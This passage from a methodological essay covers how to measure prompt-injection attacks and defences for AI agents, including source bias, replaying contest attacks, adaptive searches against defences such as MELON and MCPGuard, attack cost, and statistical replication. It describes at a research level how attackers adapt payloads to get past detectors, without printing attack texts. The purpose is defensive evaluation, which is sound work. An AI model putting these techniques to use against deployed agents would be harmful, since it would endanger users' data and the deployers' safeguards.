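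Sometimes a bound is enough to show that source bias doesn't explain a difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, had an ASR of 16% on the frozen set, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks were found against it. But even if all 344 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the ASRs on the remaining 2,335 attacks would be about 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro is still more resistant to these texts.

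### Attacks that succeeded by luck

Some attacks enter a frozen set because they happened to succeed once. Suppose each of 1,000 strings has a 10% chance of succeeding against a model on any given run. One run will produce about 100 successes, and rerunning those 100 will produce about ten. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from the Arena on the model each had originally succeeded against, and many failed.

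Using the successes from the search as the baseline can make a useless defence look good. Suppose an experimenter searches against an undefended agent, keeps only the payloads that succeed, and treats the starting ASR as 100%. If half of those payloads would fail on a second try, running each one once with a defence that does nothing will give an ASR of 50%. The experimenter can avoid this error by rerunning the selected payloads both with and without the defence and leaving the original successes out of the calculation.

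Rerunning the attacks also helps to show why they do better on their source model. If the advantage disappears in a fresh run, it was luck, but if it remains, the attacks exploit something particular to that model.

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, built several of these remedies into a benchmark called b³. They collected 194,331 unique attacks through an online game and randomly assigned each player to one of seven models for the whole game, so players couldn't switch to easier ones. They reran all 10,935 successful attacks on all seven models and ranked the attacks by average score. They kept 21 attacks for each of ten simulated applications, 210 in total, and ran each attack five times at each of three levels of protection, which gave 3,150 scored replies for each of the 34 models they tested. The models' ranking changed little when they varied how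 they selected the attacks, though the quality of the attacks mattered more than the other choices they tested.

Averaging over seven models reduces source bias, but it favours attacks that work on many models. An attack that always beats the six weakest models and never the strongest averages 0.86, while one that always beats the strongest and never the others averages 0.14 and is unlikely to be selected. The benchmark may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the most robust models are to attacks written for them.

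A set like this works well for comparing two settings of one model. Bazinska and colleagues found that turning on reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made most models less vulnerable to the same attacks. Because the attacks were identical, their wording can't explain the change. Where the attacks came from might explain some of it, since at least four of the seven models in the game had no reasoning mode and the players' attacks may therefore suit models that answer directly.

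Source bias probably works in the opposite direction in one Arena comparison. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 had an ASR of 30% with reasoning and 35% without it. Of the attacks, 211 came from the reasoning version and none came from the other, so source bias should have raised the reasoning version's ASR. The gap may be larger than five points on attacks from other sources.

### Replaying attacks on defences

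*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked defences as well as models. They sent emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message without the user's permission. To succeed, an attack had to reach the model, get past any detector and produce a tool call with the right arguments. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 unique prompts. They knew which defences they faced and received feedback on every attempt.

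The targets were Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers later replayed attacks on models that nobody had attacked in the contest, which is the third-model remedy in practice:

| Model | ASR on replayed attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% |

MetaSecAlign had scored below 5% on template-based benchmarks. The human-written attacks left much more room to see differences. GPT-4o's rate may be somewhat inflated because some of the attacks came from GPT-4o-mini, a model in the same family.

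The two phases also show how a replay can rescue a comparison. Microsoft updated its text classifier, which flags suspicious emails, before the second phase. These are the shares of attacks that each version detected, counting only attacks that triggered the tool:

| | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated classifier | 67.8% | 48.7% |

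On identical attacks, the update raised the classifier's detection rate by 7.4 points in one set and 6.2 in the other. But the later attacks were harder to detect, so someone who tested each version only on the attacks of its own phase would see detection fall from 60.4% to 48.7% and might conclude that the update had made the classifier worse. We can't say that the attacks became harder to detect in response to the new classifier, because the organisers changed several other defences at the same time and blocked close copies of earlier attacks.

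Replaying a large mixed pool can badly overstate a defence, though. Abdelnabi and colleagues prompted a language model to flag injections, and it caught 99.4% of the Phase 1 attacks that triggered the tool. But on one GPT-4o-mini level of the contest, where the attack also had to steal a figure from another email, 31.8% of the teams that faced this type of defence eventually beat it. The two percentages measure different things, but the first alone would mislead a deployer. Most attacks in the pool were written to beat some other defence, whereas the successful teams worked on this one, often for hundreds of submissions.

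That persistence is also why Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count the share of teams that succeed rather than the share of submissions. The share of submissions depends on both how hard a target is and how much effort people spend on it, since a team may develop an attack slowly on one target and then reuse it on the others in a few tries.

### Ageing and secrecy

A frozen set of attacks becomes less useful over time. Once it is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or because it turns up in text collected from the web. Abdelnabi and colleagues released their whole dataset and suggest training defences on it. They advise splitting the data by team and phase, because otherwise near-copies of the same attack could appear in both the training and test data.

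The Arena's attacks lost effectiveness quickly, even though most of them are private. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks transferred from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers work for Google DeepMind and cite Google's own safety report. Participating developers had received the attacks on their own models, but it isn't clear from the low rates whether models learned to recognise those particular attacks or became more resistant in general.

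A fresh search by Kurakin and colleagues still succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested. They used 16 agents that shared notes and could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. The scenarios differed from the Arena's. The attacker wanted an unrelated but mostly harmless tool call, which a model may be less inclined to refuse, and the researchers switched off the defences outside the model. The gap between 1% and 34% therefore doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

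They also tested whether an attacker benefits from old discoveries if it is free to write new payloads. Each search could start from a stored list of strategies with examples that had worked on an older Gemini model. These are the ASRs on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries:

| Strategies available | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 65% |
| Stored list, never updated | 27% | 66% |
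| Empty list, updated after successes | 39% | 95% |

The stored list tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but hardly helped the stronger one. Learning from successes during the test helped both. Experimenters could therefore freeze strategies instead of exact texts. Strategies might stay effective for longer, but the payloads would again vary between conditions.

Keeping the attacks private slows their ageing but limits outside scrutiny. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, chosen because they failed on every closed model. They offer to run the full set on request and share all the data with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their 210 best attacks, partly so that developers couldn't tune models to them. The withheld attacks averaged a score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the public ones. An outsider can run the published code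 but can't reproduce the main ranking, look for near-copies or check whether the judge made mistakes.

Outsiders can't easily build an equivalent set of attacks either. Kurakin and colleagues say that almost nobody shares the code or models behind adaptive attackers, because of the risk of misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences on, while their own succeeded in 6 within 25 queries.

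An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both publishing attacks and keeping them private by randomly splitting a new set in half before release and publishing only one half. If a later model resists the public half much better than the private half, its developer has probably trained on the published attacks. This test works only if near-copies of an attack are in the same half.

Gray Swan intends to refresh the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. Each new set of attacks will then also need a replay on some older models. Otherwise, a lower ASR next quarter could mean either that the models had improved or that the attacks were weaker.

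## How can an experiment let the attacker adapt and still identify the cause?

If the payload has to vary, an experimenter can fix the process that produces it. In the earlier notation, the generator finds p = g(i, c, b, s, f, r) for test case i under condition c. If the budget b, the generator's skill s and the kind of feedback f are the same in every condition, and there are enough searches to average out the luck r, only the condition can explain a difference in ASR. The condition may cause part of that difference by changing the payload, so the experiment measures the condition's total effect for that generator. Replaying the stored payloads across conditions shows how much the defence's effect depends on which payloads are used.

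### What to keep the same

Every condition needs the same attack program, with the same attacker model, instructions, opening payloads and stopping rule. The program also needs an equally detailed description of each defence, even though the text will differ. If it is given a description of one defence but not of another, a gap between their results may come from the description. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, such a description raised the attack success rate against MELON by 19 points.

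The attacker's budget has to be measured in some unit, such as attempts or spending. MELON runs the agent twice, so 200 attempts against it take roughly twice the computation of 200 attempts against the undefended agent. An attacker who pays for a private copy of the agent would get fewer attempts against MELON for the same money, so equal spending is the fairer rule. If the attacker emails a live service, the deployer pays for the extra computation, so equal attempts make more sense.

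The experimenter should give the attacker the same types of feedback in every condition, but let the content vary. If outsiders can read the agent's replies, the attack generator should receive them in every condition, including any notice that a defence blocked something. The same judge should guide the search throughout, and the same check should score the final attacks. Someone should still read a sample of verdicts from each condition, because a judge can make different errors in different conditions.

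Experimenters can easily overlook the effort spent on developing the generator. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by a cloud-computing company, describes a contest in which 22 teams each built an attacker and a defender on the same open-weight model. When the organisers switched from ten public scenarios to 21 held-out ones, one team fell at least 13 places and another rose at least 13. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the type of scenario and chose a specialised payload builder for it. The team that rose had used general methods and selected among them during the battle. Tuning a generator on the test cases in only one condition gives it a similar advantage there. It is safer to tune on separate cases and then keep the generator unchanged.

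### A standard attack procedure

Researchers who test image classifiers have had a fixed procedure of this kind since 2020, when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, none of which needs tuning for a particular defence. Two follow the classifier's gradients using different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one tries random changes without using gradients. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four, so one attack can succeed where another fails. The procedure is the same for every model, even though the altered images differ. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and for all but one they found lower robustness than the developers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then adopted AutoAttack as its standard test.

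AutoAttack is less reliable against defences that make the gradients useless, add randomness that misleads the search, or run their own optimisation before classifying each image. RobustBench therefore restricts which kinds of defence can enter. It also accepts results from stronger attacks that researchers design for a particular entry.

A standard procedure for language-model agents would have the same weakness, because a general-purpose search might take a long time to find a trick like the one that works best against MELON. Developers may also tune their defences until the standard procedure fails, which would make it less informative. An evaluator can use the standard procedure to compare systems and a tailored attack to estimate how vulnerable each one is.

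### Original and adapted attacks on the same cases

*APEX* (2026) proposes a defence that works out which actions the user's request allows before the agent reads any outside data. To test it, the researchers took existing attacks from several benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 adapt them separately to each defence and to the undefended agent. They ran the original and adapted versions of each attack on the same cases, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

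The table shows attack success rates for some of the older defences. ASB plants instructions in tool outputs, while MCPTox and MSB mostly attack through tool descriptions. MCPGuard and StackOne Defender scan those descriptions and remove suspicious tools.

| Benchmark and defence | Original attack, undefended | Original attack, defended | Adapted attack, undefended | Adapted attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
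| ASB, MELON | 41.0% | 12.5% | 86.3% | 29.5% |
| ASB, CaMeL | 41.0% | 10.8% | 86.3% | 26.3% |
| MCPTox, MCPGuard | 31.9% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 7.9% |
| MSB, MCPGuard | 37.7% | 18.9% | 46.7% | 42.9% |
| MSB, StackOne Defender | 37.7% | 23.1% | 46.7% | 12.3% |

Adaptation raised the ASR by 17 points against MELON and by 45 points against the undefended agent. MELON therefore lowered the ASR more for the adapted attacks (about 57 points) than for the original attack (28.5 points). If the researchers had adapted the attack only to the defended agent, they would have compared 41.0% for the original attack without MELON with 29.5% for the adapted attack with it, and concluded that MELON lowered the ASR by only 11.5 points.

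By contrast, MCPGuard halved the ASR of the original attack on MSB, but the adapted attacks succeeded almost as often against it as against the undefended agent. The search used only one round of three candidates for each case, so getting around the defense took little effort.

Both attacks also need to be tested on the same cases. The adaptive tests on ASB used 400 of the benchmark's 2,040 cases. The original attack succeeded on 59.8% of the full set but only 41.0% of those 400. The adapted attack succeeded on 86.3% of the 400, so the estimated effect of adaptation is about 45 percentage points. Comparing 86.3% with the full-set result would have given an estimate of about 26 points.

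Unexpectedly, the adapted attack did worse than the original against StackOne. *APEX* attributes this to StackOne becoming more conservative and rejecting more of the agent's actions, which also stopped the agent from finishing the user's tasks. The share of tasks finished fell from 78% to 32% with StackOne, but it also fell from 82% to 30% without any defence, so the adapted attacks themselves probably caused most of the loss. As with *AutoDojo*, the higher of the two ASRs, 23.1%, is the better minimum estimate of StackOne's vulnerability.

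The ASB search ranked candidates first by whether the agent completed the user's task and only then by whether the attack succeeded. It could therefore discard a working attack in favour of a harmless text that let the agent complete the user's task. A search meant to measure ASR should rank candidates by attack success, unless the attacker also needs the user's task to succeed.

Every adapted attack had a 0% success rate against APEX. On ASB, the search tried at most four new candidates per case, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts. Another test had only 44 cases, so zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 6.6% for the same kind of attack. The researchers also tried adapting attacks on AgentDojo but left out the results because the search barely improved on the original attack. This omission makes adaptation look more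 powerful than it was across everything they tried.

The researchers replayed each adapted attack only against the defence it was written for. They could measure how much MELON helps against attacks written for an undefended agent by running those 400 stored attacks against MELON, which would require no new searches.

### When the adaptive test uses different cases

The RETA paper (He et al.) reports a similar comparison. RETA trains an agent to check whether each tool call follows from the user's request. The paper tests seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B and, for each one, takes the highest ASR from five static attacks and the highest from six adaptive attacks. Averaged across the defences, the highest ASR was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, which the paper presents as evidence that static benchmarks overestimate robustness.

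That gap combines the effect of adaptation with the effect of how the cases were chosen. The static rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive rates come from 40 of those, chosen because at least one simple template had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. He and colleagues disclosed this choice, which they made to save money and keep the test difficult. But we expect static attacks to do better on those 40 cases than on the full 420, too.

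The published figures don't show how much better the adaptive attacks do than the static ones on the same cases. Against MetaSecAlign, the best static attack succeeded in 19 of 420 cases (4.5%) and the best adaptive attack in 10 of 40 (25%). The static attack may have worked in all ten of those cases too. The same is arithmetically possible for the other six defences, though not equally likely. For PIGuard, 20 of the 24 static successes would have to fall within the 40 chosen cases, which are less than a tenth of the total, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

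The highest ASR also rose on the undefended model, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so some of the increase has nothing to do with the defences. Taking the highest of six rates adds another bias, because a rate from 40 cases varies more by chance than one from 420, so the highest is more likely to be high by chance. If we average over all the attacks instead, the gap for the seven defences shrinks to about 11 points.

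He and colleagues could remove the selection effect by reporting the static attacks' ASR on the same 40 cases. Those cases were part of the static test, so this wouldn't require any new runs.

The comparison between defences doesn't have this problem, because the 40 cases and the search budgets were the same for every defence. The most successful search broke RETA in 3 cases and MetaSecAlign in 10. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.09, depending on how many cases the search broke under both defences. RETA is probably more robust than MetaSecAlign against this search, but 40 cases with one search each leave some doubt.

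### Varying the rounds or the attacker

An experiment can also fix the cases and targets and vary only how many rounds the attacker gets. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) uses 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. The attacker reads the earlier replies and changes its approach, while the defender treats each round as a new conversation. If only the first round counts, the attack success rate is between 0% and 1%. With 15 rounds, it is between 8.3% and 19.0%.

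The scenarios, attackers and scoring are the same in both figures, so they can't explain the increase. But as in *BrowseSafe++*, the extra tries alone could account for part of it. If an opening attack worked 1% of the time, at least one of 15 independent openings could succeed in up to 14% of battles. The experiment therefore also needs an arm with 15 fresh openings and no feedback. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this when they hid the feedback and still allowed three injections.

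Jain and colleagues also had each of three attacker models attack each of three defenders. Together, the attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. Part of that gain may come from the extra battles, since three attackers had three times as many as one. Comparing the three attackers with a single attacker given the same total number of battles would test whether variety itself helps.

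Crossing attackers with defenders also shows whether large differences between scenarios are lost in an overall ASR. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall ASRs, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Opus would look much worse in a test with more scenarios like that one, so a comparison of two models should use the same scenarios and report results for each scenario.

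The choice of scenarios also affects how large the differences between systems look. The organisers of the contest that Lambda describes kept only scenarios that separated strong attackers and defenders from weak ones. This makes differences easier to detect, but they may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

The experimenter can also vary what the attacker knows about its target. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares a generic attacker, which has to use one template against every model, with a targeted attacker, which can pick a template for each model. Both choose their templates using one set of runs and are scored on another, so a template gets no credit for luck in the runs used to select it. The paper measured whether the model recognised the injection, not whether the attack succeeded. The targeted attacker lowered GPT-5.4's recognition rate by 19.6 points.

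A static attack used for comparison needs the same treatment. If the experimenter picks the best static template after seeing the test results, the static attack looks too strong and adaptation seems to add too little. A weak default template has the opposite effect. Bhatti and Vaddina measured a similar bias in evaluations of safety routers, which send each request to one of several models. Evaluators often compare a router with the best single model, and some use the test data to identify that model. When the test requests came from new categories, choosing the model this way made its rate of harmful outputs look 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower than that of a model chosen beforehand. With randomly split data, the difference was at most 3 points.

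Repeating the same searches can also show which part of a defence matters. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changed how MetaSecAlign trains a model by adding strong attacks found by search and replacing the loss function. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, training on the strong attacks reduced the ASR by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss function reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The first range is much wider, so the benefit of training on strong attacks depends heavily on which attack generator is used in the test.

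### Attack cost as an outcome

The ASR at a single attempt budget doesn't show how much extra effort a defence requires of the attacker. Chen and colleagues allowed 800 attempts per task on AgentDojo and found an ASR of 8.8% for their model and 78.8% for MetaSecAlign. A deployer needs to know how many of those successes came in the first ten attempts, because an attacker may not get 800 before someone notices.

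He and colleagues report that successful attacks on Qwen3-4B needed a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against MetaSecAlign. They suggest that attackers have to search further to beat RETA. The evidence for this is thin, because their results imply only 7 successful searches against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign, out of 240 each. The medians also combine six attack methods that define an iteration differently, so they depend partly on which methods succeeded.

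More generally, leaving out failed searches can make a defence appear to help the attacker. If a defence stopped every attack that needed more than ten attempts but none of the easier ones, the median number of attempts among successful attacks would fall. Reporting the ASR at several budgets avoids this problem because failed searches stay in the denominator. Well under half of the 240 searches against each defence succeeded, so the true median number of attempts needed is above the budget for both.

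The average cost of a success should also include what the attacker spent on failures. Suppose an attacker makes up to 200 attempts on each of 100 cases. Without a defence, 80 searches succeed after an average of 20 attempts. With the defence, 60 succeed after an average of 80. The number of attempts per success is

- undefended: (80 × 20 + 20 × 200) / 80 = 70
- defended: (60 × 80 + 40 × 200) / 60 ≈ 213

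The ASR falls by only 20 points, but each success takes three times as many attempts. That might deter a criminal who sends thousands of similar emails for small gains, but it would hardly matter to someone pursuing a single valuable target. The result also depends on when the attacker gives up, since one who abandons difficult cases after 50 attempts would waste fewer on failures. The evaluator should therefore state the limit and preferably test more than one.

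Attempts are a convenient unit, but counting them leaves out time and money. Training an attacker by reinforcement learning may take days of computation before the first attempt, and a person may spend an hour on each message. A comparison of different methods should therefore report these too. If the attacker can reuse a trained generator on many targets, the training time and money per target may be small.

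### Repeating the search

The variation between seeds described earlier shows how much a search can depend on luck. Lambda reports that about 9% of the winning attacks in its contest had a nearly identical text that failed, sometimes because of one word. A comparison of adaptive attacks should therefore count each search run, rather than each test of a payload, as one replicate.

Suppose each search produces one payload, which the experimenter then tests on n cases. If the payloads' true success rates have a standard deviation of σ between searches, and v is the variance of a single test, the average over m searches has a standard error of about

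√(σ²/m + v/(m × n))

Suppose the success rate is 30% and the standard deviation between payloads from different searches, σ, is 10 points. Testing one payload on 100 cases gives a standard error of 11.0 points, and testing it on 1,000 cases lowers that only to 10.1. Running four searches and testing each payload on 25 cases gives a standard error of 6.8 points with the same total of 100 tests, but requires three more searches.

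For a comparison between two conditions, suppose the ASR from a complete run has a standard deviation of 4 points. With m runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

4 × √(2/m)

The standard error of the difference between conditions is about 3.3 points with three runs per condition and about 1.6 with twelve. The 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side of the estimate with three runs, because the experimenter also has to estimate the spread from very little data, and about 3.4 points with twelve. An experiment with three runs per condition could easily miss a defence that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 5 points, while one with twelve would usually detect it.

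What counts as one run depends on the design. If a search produces a universal payload, each search is one run. If the generator searches separately for each case, one run is the full set of searches. If the attacker is a trained model, a run includes the training.

Making a search repeatable is different from replicating it. He et al. set the temperature to zero for the models they evaluated and list a single random seed for their strongest search. Another group could check the result by using the same seed, but would need new seeds to find out how much the result depended on chance.

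Commercial models and the servers that run them can change during a long experiment. If all the undefended runs happen in March and all the defended ones in April, an update could look like the effect of the defence. Alternating defended and undefended runs, or running them in random order, reduces this risk.

### Live red teams

Security researchers faced the same difficulty with human attackers long before language models. A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission. Around 2000, the US defence research agency DARPA ran experiments in which live red teams attacked computer systems with different protections. Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood used that experience to propose "adversary work factor", the effort an attacker needs to reach a goal, as a measure of security.

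Live teams can invent attacks that no program would generate, but they make poor experimental controls. They are usually few, their skills differ, and they can't forget one version of a system before attacking the next. Randomly assigning each team to a single version prevents this carry-over, but it takes many teams to average out differences in skill. With only two or three teams, each could attack both versions, with the order varied between teams, which would at least show whether order made a difference.

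Aland proposed running replicable techniques beside the live red team. The experimenter can repeat these techniques exactly in each condition, so they help show whether the system changed. The live team shows what the replicable techniques miss. If the replicable techniques do equally well in two conditions but the live team does much better in one, the team may have found a weakness specific to that condition, or it may have been more skilled or had more practice. Recording the team's successful attacks and replaying them in both conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

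### Matching the design to the question

| Research question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Does a change make the system respond differently to the same attack? | Identical payloads in every condition, with a paired analysis |
| Does a defence still help after attackers respond to it? | The same search procedure in each condition, on the same cases, with several runs |
| How much does the effect depend on the attacker's response? | Separate searches, followed by a replay of every payload in every condition |
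| Does feedback help the attacker, or only extra tries? | Equal numbers of attempts, with and without feedback |
| Does a defence make attacks more expensive? | ASR at several budgets and cost per success, including failed searches |
| How vulnerable is one system to a determined attacker? | Tailored searches and a live red team, with the highest ASR reported as a minimum |
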